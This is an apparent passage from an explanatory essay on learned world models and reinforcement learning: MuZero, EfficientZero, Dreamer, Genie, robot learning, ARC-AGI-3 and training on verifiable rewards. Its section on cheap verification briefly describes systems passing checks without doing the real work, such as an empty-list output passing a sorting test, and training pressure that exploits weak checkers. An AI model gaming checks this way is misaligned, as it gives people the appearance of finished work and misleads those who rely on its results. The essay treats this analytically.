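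Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether the learned model could support longer searches than those used in training. MuZero trained on Go with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. When the trained program was given up to 10 seconds, it kept improving and matched AlphaZero searching with the real rules. Their 2020 announcement reports a test with up to 50 seconds per move, which raised MuZero's strength by more than 1,000 Elo points, roughly the gap between a strong amateur and the best professional. Its strength at each search time was almost the same as with a perfect simulator.

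In Atari, more search helped only a little, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate than the Go model. The policy alone also played well by the end of training.

The search was more useful during training. On Ms. Pac-Man, the team replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action without a model. With the same network size and amount of training, the program learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. MuZero learned well even with six simulations per move, too few to try all eight possible actions.

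### Errors away from familiar play

Unlike a perfect simulator, which is equally accurate for common and unusual moves, a learned model has data only on what the program tried. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the consequences in three games without chance events: Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, a version of Lunar Lander, and the Atari game Breakout. They trained 20 to 30 copies of MuZero on each game. For sequences of actions, they compared the total reward the model predicted with the total the real game gave.

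The errors were close to zero over short sequences but grew with each further step, even for sequences that MuZero would have chosen and that were no longer than those used in training. Errors were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same program reached later. As with the red room, the search cannot find a better way to play if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

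He and colleagues then removed the search's usual guidance. They gave every action equal probability instead of using the learned policy, and they estimated values by random play inside the model. The search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it partly worked, but far less well than the same search in the true game. When they restored the learned policy, search improved on it modestly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but never in Breakout.

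In AlphaZero, the policy saves time by directing the search towards promising moves. *What model does MuZero learn?* concludes that in MuZero it also keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is most accurate. This limits how far planning can improve on what the program already does.

The test was harsher than normal use, because MuZero ordinarily has its value network as well. With both networks, searching beat the policy alone by a wide margin in all three games, but He and colleagues note that some of that gain may come from the value network. They also cite Hamrick and colleagues, who found that in most tasks searching helped mainly by improving the data and targets for training, and added little after training.

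Guei and colleagues asked why MuZero nevertheless plays so well. They studied Go on a small 9-by-9 board, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong, using much smaller networks than DeepMind's. In the board games, the decoded pictures matched the true boards reasonably well throughout a game, with some mistakes. In the Atari games, they stayed close for five steps, the number used in training, and then drifted. Small moving objects such as the ball and the ghosts blurred or disappeared.

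Part of the explanation is that the search judges a move by the mean of many value estimates, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the true value is 0.2, estimates of 0.5, 0, 0.3 and 0 are all wrong, but their mean is right. Averaging over 15 or 30 steps reduced the error considerably in Go but made almost no difference in Pong, because the Pong estimates tended to be wrong in the same direction. Guei and colleagues show that a search with inaccurate values can still settle on the best move if the average error shrinks to zero, though their Pong results suggest that this condition doesn't always hold.

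More search simulations made MuZero stronger at Go and Gomoku, even though large search trees reached an average depth of about 30 moves and training had covered only five. Pong was too easy for the amount of search to matter. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. This kind of search converges on the best action if it has a perfect simulator and enough time, but when the model is flawed, more errors can accumulate as the tree grows.

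### Chance and hidden information

A model that returns one next state per action cannot represent a roll of the dice. DeepMind's extension, Stochastic MuZero, splits each step in two (Schrittwieser, 2022, *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*). The action first leads to an "afterstate", such as the backgammon board after a player has moved and before the opponent rolls. A chance outcome, such as the roll, then leads to the next state. The search alternates between choosing an action and drawing a chance outcome according to the model's predicted probabilities.

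The program learns the chance outcomes rather than being given them. During training, an additional network assigns what happened next to one of a set of codes, and the model learns to predict how likely each code is from the afterstate. In backgammon, the model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which has no chance events, it used only one, and the program played as well as the original MuZero.

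Stochastic MuZero also outperformed the best earlier programs at 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which new tiles appear at random, even though those programs used the real simulator. At backgammon, it beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon, a strong conventional program. GNU Backgammon examines several million positions per move at that setting, and Stochastic MuZero used a far smaller search. Learned models can therefore handle random events, at least when there are few possible outcomes and plenty of practice.

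Hidden information is harder to handle, and Noam Brown, who built the poker program Libratus, told Quanta Magazine that most real-world strategic interactions involve it. Schrittwieser suggests that Stochastic MuZero can handle hidden cards because they look random to the player. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) takes a similar approach to chess, treating the opponent's replies as random events in the environment. Its method significantly outperformed a version of MuZero trained on recorded games.

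An opponent's hidden cards differ from a dice roll because the opponent knows them and acts on them. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (2025) explains that sound lookahead has to consider all the hidden states consistent with what both players know, which MuZero's search does not do. Its method learns a simplified model for this purpose, but only for two-player games without chance events, which excludes poker. *SkyNet* (2026), which develops another approach, still lists hidden information as a problem that neither MuZero nor its main extensions address.

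### Video compression

MuZero's first practical use was in video compression for YouTube. The program that compresses a video, called a codec, chooses a number from 0 to 255 for every frame, which sets how much detail to discard. Bits used on a quiet opening scene can't be used for a busy ending, so the choice requires planning ahead. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained MuZero to make these choices, using 20,000 clips of a few seconds each.

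An attempt scored +1 if it did better than the running average of the program's earlier attempts at the same clip and target size, and −1 if it did worse. Staying under the size limit took priority over picture quality. On 3,062 new clips, the better of two versions needed 6.28% fewer bits than the codec's standard method for the same quality. It exceeded the size limit in 16% of cases, against 64% for the standard method. *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (DeepMind, 2022) reports an average saving of 4% in live use on part of YouTube's traffic. DeepMind (2023) later extended the work to choosing how the codec groups frames and which frames it uses as references for others.

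This was a real product with no written rules for how one frame's setting affects the rest of the video, but it kept the other conditions that made Go easy. The codec is software, so the team could run it for every practice attempt, and a program computed the score. Even so, Mandhane and colleagues found that the model couldn't learn the dynamics well enough for search by predicting only policy and value. It also had to predict various measurements of the encoding. The finished system doesn't search, because it has to choose settings quickly, and instead uses the setting its policy ranks highest.

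The score was also a less faithful measure of success than a win at Go. The 6.28% saving is based on a quality measure that counts pixel errors, which MuZero was trained on. The saving was 1.88% under VMAF, a measure meant to reflect how viewers perceive quality. Anton Zhernov, one of the researchers, described the project to Fortune (2022) as "one tiny step into the real world".

### Bengio's doubt and the premise that MuZero weakened

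Yoshua Bengio warned in 2018 that a learned model differs hugely from a perfect one, especially when reality is complex. The evidence supports his point about complexity better than the general claim. In Go, MuZero's learned model was almost as useful as the real rules, even in searches hundreds of times longer than those used in training. In Atari games, which are visually more complex, the model's errors limited how much search could help. MuZero still set a new record on Atari, so a large difference in accuracy does not necessarily lead to an equally large difference in results.

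MuZero reached superhuman play without being given the rules, so the strong version of the objection, which treats every condition as necessary, fails for known rules. In the comparison of six kinds of work, a "no" under known rules is therefore less of an obstacle than it appears. MuZero did not weaken the case for the other two conditions, because every result described here, including the compression of YouTube videos, came from software that could run as often as the researchers could afford and return a score automatically.

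MuZero could also use an imperfect model safely because it could correct the model through many practice games. If the model overrates a move in Go, MuZero plays the move, loses, and trains on the result, which takes little time and harms no one. Silver mentioned personalised medicine as one possible use of MuZero. A model that overrated a treatment would need the same kind of correction, but each correction could take months and harm a patient.

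## Unlimited practice: how far learned simulators reduce the need for real experience

MuZero learned without being given the rules, but its standard version played about ten years' worth of each Atari game. Few tasks outside software allow that much practice. A system is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. A program that matches a human player after two hours of play is more sample-efficient than one that takes 900 hours, even if it uses far more computing time per hour of play. Using more computation to reduce the number of trials is usually worthwhile when trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

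A system can reduce its need for real experience by learning a model from the experience it has, then planning or practising inside that model. It can also use knowledge from elsewhere. For example, someone playing an unfamiliar video game already knows that keys open doors and that long falls are bad, so they don't have to learn this by repeatedly losing lives.

A simulator written from the rules of Go contains everything there is to know about the game, so a program can keep learning from it for as long as it has computing power. But a learned model is limited to the information supplied by its data and design, so reusing it for practice can improve a program's skill but adds no facts about the world. If no patient on record ever took two particular drugs together, a model trained on those records can only guess at the effect of the combination.

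### EfficientZero: Atari from two hours of play

The Atari 100k benchmark limits a program to 100,000 actions in each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. DQN, the early Atari program, used 500 times as much. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, found that MuZero did poorly with so little play. They made three changes to it and called the result EfficientZero.

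EfficientZero's most important change to MuZero was to give the model more to learn from. MuZero learns only from a reward, a value and a policy at each step of play, which is enough over billions of frames but not over 400,000. In EfficientZero, the dynamics function predicts the hidden state that will follow an action, and the representation function computes a hidden state from the image that actually followed. Training pulls the predicted state towards the computed one, which supplies at least a few hundred target numbers per step.

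EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps, which the search needs anyway, rather than the reward at every step, as MuZero does. This means it does not have to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. If a Pong player stands still while the ball approaches, for example, anyone can see that the player will lose the point, but not on which frame.

The last change dealt with old games. MuZero's value target includes several rewards from a stored game. When data are scarce, a program has to reuse games that it played when it was much worse, and those rewards reflect the old policy's mistakes. EfficientZero uses fewer real rewards from older games:

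z₀ = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γˡ⁻¹uₗ + γˡνₗ

The older the game, the smaller *l* is. The estimate νₗ comes from a new search with the current network, starting from the position after *l* steps.

The table's scores for the 26 games use the same scale as MuZero's earlier Atari results. The human testers had also practised for about two hours. SPR, the previous record holder, learns without tree search.

| System | Mean score | Median score |
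|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| SPR | 70.4% | 41.5% |
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| EfficientZero without the hidden-state comparison | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| EfficientZero without reward totals | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| EfficientZero without the correction for old games | 147.5% | 83.6% |

The mean overstates EfficientZero's typical performance, because two games supply more than 40% of it. The program scored about 1,430% of the human level in Breakout and 710% in Demon Attack. It beat the human in 14 of the 26 games, but reached only 2.5% in Seaquest and 0.1% in Private Eye. The explanatory essay *EfficientZero* points out that the benchmark also leaves out games where the first reward is very hard to find, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

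The essay also notes that the human testers had years of experience of the world, while EfficientZero started from random weights. Its performance after two hours of play therefore depended almost entirely on how well it reused that experience. Earlier programs needed billions of frames because of how they learned, since Atari itself can be learned from far fewer.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the result

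In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero in a written debate with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AI to advance fast but without large sudden jumps. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view in an area where DeepMind had made a substantial effort. He also argued that the improvement should be measured by how many frames the previous best method would need to catch up, rather than by scores. The writer Gwern Branwen had guessed that the more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many frames.

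Christiano agreed that frames were the right unit but was not very surprised. DeepMind had not designed MuZero to learn from very few frames, and MuZero had never held the record for doing so. SPR, from a much smaller academic group, already trained its network to predict its own later hidden states. Adding that idea to MuZero's search was an obvious way to improve both, though few academics had the patience to rebuild MuZero. He guessed that the field had improved fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was not far from that trend, although he suspected the true figure was higher. He said he would be really surprised if the paper proved crucial to making reinforcement learning work on robots, where much larger and richer teams were competing.

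Yudkowsky replied that the step to world-changing AI might also come from a line of research that few people had worked on. They disagreed about whether decisive advances come from crowded fields, and one Atari result could not settle that. Neither doubted that the amount of data needed had fallen by a factor of several in about a year, with no new source of experience.

### Dreamer: practising inside the model

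MuZero and EfficientZero use their models to look ahead before they act. Dreamer, a series of systems from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, uses its model for practice. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which combines a world model with an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates how much reward will follow.

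While the system plays the real game, the model learns from stored experience to predict the next hidden state, the reward and whether the game continues. It also has to rebuild the screen image from the hidden state. Training then starts from a stored moment and lets the actor play on inside the model for 16 steps, without any real actions. The critic learns a target for each imagined step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

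Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, and Rₜ₊₁ is the same target one step later. The constant λ sets the balance between the critic's estimate and the rest of the imagined sequence. At the sixteenth step the target is the critic's estimate, which stands in for all later rewards. Training makes the actor more likely to choose actions that led to more reward than the critic predicted. In the real game, the actor chooses its moves without a search.

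DreamerV3 used the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari to simulated robots. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, a video game that generates a new random landscape each time. To get a diamond, a player has to gather or make a series of 12 materials and tools, which takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in their preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, that every copy they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps of play, with no human examples. Each copy trained on one GPU for nine days. At the game's 20 steps per second, 100 million steps would take 58 days.

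When Hafner and colleagues removed the training signal from reconstructing the screen image, Dreamer's performance fell more than when they removed the signal from rewards and values. EfficientZero's largest gain also came from making the model predict more than rewards and values. MuZero's idea of modelling only what matters for planning seems to suit systems with plenty of data, because a system with little data also needs to learn from what each image contains.

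They also varied network size from 12 million to 400 million parameters. Larger networks scored higher and needed less play to reach the same score, as did systems that trained more often on each stored step. The experiment covered only two game-like tasks, but in both, more computing reduced the experience required.

### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

A half-trained robot can break things, so its designers may want it to learn before it acts. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried this in Minecraft. Their system, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did not play the real game until its final test. It first learned to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict rewards, and finally practised inside its own model of the game.

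The table compares it with DreamerV3 and with VPT, an OpenAI system that learned mainly from web videos.

| System | Recorded play | Its own play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, imitation only | 2,500 hours, plus 270,000 hours of web video | None | Made sticks in 53% of test games |
| VPT with reinforcement learning | The same | 194,000 hours | Obtained diamonds |
| DreamerV3 | None | 1,400 hours | Every trained copy found a diamond at some point |
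| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None | Found a diamond in 0.7% of test games |

The rows are not directly comparable because DreamerV3 had simpler controls, with single commands for making tools, while Dreamer 4 used the mouse and keyboard as a person does. Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of its hour-long test games and an iron pickaxe in 29%. An agent trained by imitation and built on Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose image and text model, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice inside the learned simulator helped more with the harder items.

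Seven diamonds in 1,000 games is a low rate for a system that learned from experienced players. The result shows that a program can learn a task of more than 20,000 actions from recordings, but not that it can learn the task reliably.

Dreamer 4 also needed surprisingly little data on players' actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions of it on all the video but included the mouse and keyboard actions for only part of it. With 100 hours of actions, the model predicted the effects of actions 85% as well as with all 2,541 hours by one measure of image similarity, and equally well by another. In a further test, the training data included actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, and just video from two very different regions of the game. The model still predicted the effects of actions in those regions 76% to 80% as well as one trained with all the actions. If the same holds outside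 Minecraft, a robot's model could learn mostly from ordinary video, which is plentiful, with a small amount of robot data to connect movements with results.

### Why learned simulators fail

Small mistakes add up when a model predicts from its own predictions. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and one error spoils everything after it. The chance that the model is still right after *n* steps is pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance after 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

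| Accuracy per step | After 16 steps | After 100 steps | After 24,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | Almost 0% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 9% |

DreamerV3 practises in imagined stretches of 16 steps, whereas a typical 20-minute search for a diamond in Minecraft takes 24,000 actions. No current model could imagine the whole search accurately, so Dreamer starts each stretch from a moment in its real experience and uses a critic to estimate the rewards that would follow the stretch.

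In practice, one error can make the next more likely by putting the model in a situation unlike anything in its data. When people tried to build a wall inside Oasis, an earlier learned version of Minecraft, the model added large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4 let human players complete 14 of 16 test tasks inside its model, compared with 5 in the larger version of Oasis. Hafner and colleagues still call the model "far from a full clone of the game". It can draw on only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

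Many of a learned simulator's errors, however, do no harm. Getting the shade of the sky wrong, for example, rarely changes what a player should do. A system that keeps observing the real world while acting also starts each prediction from a new observation, so its errors have less time to accumulate.

The other problem is that training selects for the model's mistakes. If 100 plans are all really worth 0.5 and the model's estimates are off by about 0.1 in either direction, the plan that looks best will have an estimated value of about 0.75, because the model overrated it most. Trying 10,000 plans would raise that estimate to about 0.89, but the chosen plan would still be worth 0.5. A policy that trains for a long time inside a flawed model also learns to exploit the model's errors. If the model wrongly predicts that walking into a certain wall produces diamonds, the policy will learn to walk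 into that wall.

The usual way to stop a policy from exploiting its model's errors is to collect more real experience, which is how MuZero corrects its model. Dreamer 4 learned from a fixed set of recordings and could not do this, so its designers penalised the policy for moving too far from the recorded players' behaviour. They also trained the model's predictions on a fair sample of all the recordings, because a model that mostly saw successful play would have predicted success too readily. EfficientZero's value targets begin with real rewards and use the model only for the remainder, a design Ye and colleagues chose partly to limit this exploitation.

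These protections can rule out a much better strategy because, as in MuZero's search, they keep the system close to familiar behaviour. Extra planning inside a learned model therefore helps a more capable system only until the model's errors begin to determine which plan looks best, after which the system needs a real trial.

### Generated worlds

Another line of work tries to give agents many different worlds to practice in. When introducing its Genie 2 model, Google DeepMind (2024) said that a shortage of rich and varied training environments had held back general agents. A person can write a simulator for Go in an afternoon, but simulating a kitchen, forest or warehouse in detail takes much longer.

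*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model of the same name that generates virtual worlds from a written description. A user can move through these worlds in real time, at 24 frames per second, for a few minutes. The model produces each frame from the earlier frames and the user's actions, and its memory of a place's appearance lasts about a minute. Google DeepMind tested the worlds with SIMA, its agent for 3D virtual settings, which pursued assigned goals by sending movement commands to Genie 3. This tested whether an agent could operate in the worlds, but not whether practice there would make it better at anything in the real world.

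Genie 3's stated limitations matter for that use. Agents can perform only a narrow range of actions, several independent characters are hard to simulate together, and the model doesn't reproduce real places with perfect geographic accuracy. Genie 3 also has no information about an agent's goal, so someone has to provide the score separately.

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 in October 2026. According to the company's *Genie 4*, its Gemini models now help keep the simulated events coherent. Genie 4 also produces sound, a first for Google's real-time world models (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Citing The Verge, the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports that scenes stay coherent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in the public trial version of Genie 3 (2026, *谷歌世界模型Genie 4似乎很强，但只能撑2分钟？*). Google acknowledges that objects and details can still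 drift (Popular AI, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through*). By 18 November, subscribers to Google's most expensive AI plan could use Genie 4 (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

Google's *Project Genie* contrasts chess and Go, which the company's earlier agents played, with the more diverse real world, which Genie is meant to help agents handle. Generated worlds offer more variety than a single board game. Two minutes in one is enough to practise opening an unfamiliar door, but not running a warehouse. A generated world may also look right to a viewer but misrepresent the door's weight, which a robot needs to know.

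### From simulation to real robots

Roboticists call this difference between simulated and real behaviour the simulation-to-reality gap. It affects simulators that people write by hand as well as learned ones. A robot that holds a one-kilogram part between two fingers needs each finger to press with a force of at least

N = mg / (2μ)

where *m* is the mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and μ describes how much the surfaces grip. If the simulator assumes a μ of 0.6, then 8.2 newtons is enough. If the real surface is oily and μ is 0.4, the robot needs 12.3 newtons. A policy that learned to grip as gently as possible in the simulator would drop every real part, after a perfect record in training.

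A common remedy is to vary the simulator during training, though this helps only with the differences that somebody thought to vary. If the friction coefficient μ ranges from 0.3 to 0.8, the robot can learn to press with 16.3 newtons, which holds the part in every case but may crush something fragile. It can also learn to feel the part slipping and tighten its grip, which works better but requires the simulator to represent slipping well.

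Learning on the real robot avoids the gap between simulation and reality, and a learned model can make that practical. In *DayDreamer* (2022), Philipp Wu and colleagues used an earlier version of Dreamer to teach a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in about an hour of real time, with no simulator. *DreamerNav*, a 2025 paper on robot navigation in changing indoor spaces, presents learned models as a sample-efficient way to train controllers. For Dreamer 4, Hafner and colleagues trained a model on video of a robot arm. People could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects, turn over a bowl or move a towel, and the results looked physically accurate. These actions are short and simple, and looking accurate is a weaker test than whether skills learned in the model work on a real arm.

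*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A production line has real friction and real parts, and it can't be reset like a simulation, so this is much stronger evidence than any score in a simulator, including those of the language models that can now control a simulated humanoid. The result shows that methods trained on large amounts of data can cope with physical contact, though a success rate alone doesn't show how much real practice a system needed.

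At 96% success, the robot fails once in 25 attempts. If a production line allowed only one failure in 1,000, the robot would have fewer failures to learn from as it approached that rate. With 30-second attempts, it would fail every 12 or 13 minutes at 96% success, but only about every eight hours at 99.9%. Confirming the higher rate would take roughly 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure, or 25 hours on one robot. A factory can do this for one task, and several robots can share the work, but it would have to repeat at least some of the testing whenever the parts changed.

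### ARC-AGI-3: unknown rules and few trials

The most striking recent change has come from the second way to need less experience, which is to bring in knowledge from elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive games with unstated rules, so players must experiment to learn what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading AI models scored under 1%.

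By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup, so nearly 30 points depended on the software connecting the model to the games. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

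Domingos objected in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero played millions of games, far more than a human champion needed. Results on ARC-AGI-3 answer much of that objection. Unlike MuZero and EfficientZero, which began with random weights, the models tested there bring what they learned from enormous amounts of text, images and earlier training, much as a person brings years of ordinary life to a new game. They can guess that a coloured bar might be a timer or that a matching shape might be a key. They still need all that experience, but it no longer has to come from the task at hand, and a company can pay for it once and use it on many new tasks.

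The games are still much easier to learn than most open-world tasks. A program runs them, so a player who gets stuck can start again, and the same program decides whether a level is complete. Their designers also chose rules that people can discover within a reasonable number of moves. There is no such guarantee in biology, where the effect of a drug may depend on a gene that nobody has measured. Even a model trained on every medical paper would need that measurement.

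## Cheap verification: when a task can be scored automatically

Almost every success described so far depended on an instant, automatic score. MuZero wasn't given the rules, and EfficientZero learned Atari games from two hours of play, but in both cases a program scored each attempt. Automatic scoring is therefore the best candidate for the most important condition. Mathematics is a good test of this idea because a proof has no board or opponent, yet a computer can check one as reliably as it can score a game of Go.

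### Cheap scores and faithful scores

Verification is cheap if it is fast, automatic and repeatable, and faithful if the score matches what people want. Checking a Sudoku is both. A program can confirm in well under a second that a finished grid keeps the printed digits and contains every digit once in each row, column and box. Any grid that passes is a full solution.

Software tests take little effort to run, but they check only part of what the programmer wants. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts a list, and tests it by checking that no item in the output is smaller than the one before it. A function that always returns an empty list would pass. A better test would also check that the output contains the same items as the input, but someone has to think of adding that check.

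A diet's effect on health is hard to check quickly and accurately. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes seconds to propose but would take years to evaluate. A shorter study could measure cholesterol after a month, but cholesterol is only a rough guide to how long people will live.

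Wei points out that people can make checking easier by doing some of the work beforehand. An answer key makes it quick to check the final answer to a competition problem, and a thorough set of tests saves a reviewer from reading code line by line.

### The verifier's law

According to Wei's "verifier's law", AI is easier to train on a task the easier the task is to check, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to check. He lists five conditions:

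- Everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- A computer can check many solutions at once.
- The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The score ranks solutions from worse to better, instead of only passing or failing them.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in November 2025. In his view, a system can practise a task if the task is resettable (the system can start a new attempt), efficient (it can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automatic process can score each attempt). The first two conditions amount to unlimited trials, and the third amounts to an instant score. Neither Wei's list nor Karpathy's requires known rules, which is consistent with MuZero's success without them.

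Parts of Wei's law only restate how the training works. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and Wei treats being able to check solutions as equivalent to being able to set up reinforcement learning. On that reading, the claim that reinforcement learning works wherever solutions can be checked is true but uninformative.

The law is also hard to refute with a counterexample because it covers only "solvable" tasks. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) describes the problem of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs, and it can score a near miss by counting the missing friendships, but nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group. If AI never finds one, a defender of the law can reply that no fast method exists.

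Wei's evidence has a similar weakness. He observes that AI has solved most benchmarks in the field, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But he also notes that a hard-to-check benchmark would be unlikely to become popular, which leaves few of them for comparison.

The law does help explain why systems might learn faster on checkable tasks. A pass-or-fail score carries the most information, one bit per attempt, when the system passes half the time. If it passes once in 1,000 attempts, the average attempt carries only about 0.01 bits. Faster checks, more checks at once and less noise all increase the information a system receives per day. A system scored every second receives 86,400 scores a day, while a diet researcher may wait years for one. Wei's wording implies that the gain is proportional to how easily a task can be checked, but this reasoning doesn't show that.

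Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives the example of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Anyone can write one in a single line, but no general method can determine whether any given program halts. The paper argues that people often assume checking is easier because they think about problems that are already easy to check.

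In the discussion below that essay, one reader replied that a customer rarely needs to judge every possible piece of work. Someone who has asked for a pile of sand more than six inches tall can reject one that is barely that tall and ask for a taller one. The customer can also send back any program that does not obviously halt. According to a reply, this strategy is weaker against an adversary, who will look for work that seems fine and isn't. For example, confirming a reported security flaw is usually easy, but confirming that a program has no flaws is much harder.

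Training can create this kind of pressure unintentionally, because it reinforces any behaviour that passes the check. A checker that works well on ordinary attempts may therefore fail once a system has trained against it over millions of attempts.

### Training on verifiable rewards

In 2025, training on verifiable rewards became a standard stage in building language models. It is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and it works as follows:

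1. Developers start with a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from an enormous amount of writing and code.
2. The model writes several separate attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program compares each final answer with an answer key, or runs each piece of code against tests. A correct attempt earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0.
4. Training makes the text of the better attempts slightly more likely and the text of the worse ones slightly less likely.
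5. The model moves on to other problems, and the cycle repeats.

A common version of step 4, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, r̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training changes the model in proportion to these numbers.

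If all eight attempts are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. A network with random weights would almost never write a correct proof or program by chance, so training starts from a pretrained model, which can already produce some correct ones.

AlphaZero could start from random weights because it played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was. Training on verifiable rewards has no opponent to adjust the difficulty, so developers have to keep finding problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for the model.

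There is usually no tree search either. AlphaZero's search produced an improved policy at every position, whereas here a single score covers an attempt that may run to thousands of words. When the answer is correct, training reinforces every step that led to it, including any mistakes. It takes many attempts for the steps that usually help to be reinforced more than those that don't. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek reported that it had tried tree search and abandoned it, partly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves. Training on verifiable rewards without tree search still raised one version of the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%.

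The answer key is available only during training. As *Rethinking Verifiability* explains, the goal is a model that also solves new problems whose answers nobody can supply in advance. On those problems, the model has to judge its own work, for example by noticing a contradiction and going back. Whether the same training helps on tasks that no program can check is a separate question.

### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

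AlphaProof, DeepMind's prover from the 2024 Mathematical Olympiad, is AlphaZero's closest descendant. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into roughly 80 million statements in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement with a tree search whose moves were proof steps, and it trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. Mistranslated problems did little harm because they were usually still definite statements that AlphaProof could train on.

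For the hardest Olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated large numbers of variants over two to three days and trained on those as well. The easier variants helped it work up to the original problem.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, also uses an automatic score but doesn't train a network. It shows a language model existing programs and their scores, and asks it to suggest improvements. An evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. One problem it worked on, which Wei uses as an example, is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. AlphaEvolve reduced the best known side length from 3.943 to 3.931.

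| System | Starting point | Source of practice | How it searches | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Random weights | Games against itself | Tree search over moves | A player |
| Training on verifiable rewards | Pretrained language model | Many problems with answers or tests | Usually no explicit search | A model for new problems |
| AlphaProof | Network pretrained on code and mathematics | Many statements in Lean | Tree search over proof steps | A prover for new statements |
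| AlphaEvolve | Existing language models | One problem at a time | Repeated changes to the best programs | A solution to that problem |

AlphaEvolve does not have to generalise, because when it works on an important unsolved problem, a solution to that problem is enough. Wei notes that machine learning normally treats success on the training problem alone as a failure, called overfitting.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026

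Proofs are a standard example of something easy to check and hard to find. In 1956 Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann that if a machine could find a proof of length *n* in about *n* or *n*² steps, it could replace mathematicians' reasoning on yes-or-no questions, as 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) recounts. A slide at a mathematics conference in January 2025 described proofs as suited to chess techniques, according to Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025). By then AI had done well on competition problems, and over the next two years it moved on to research.

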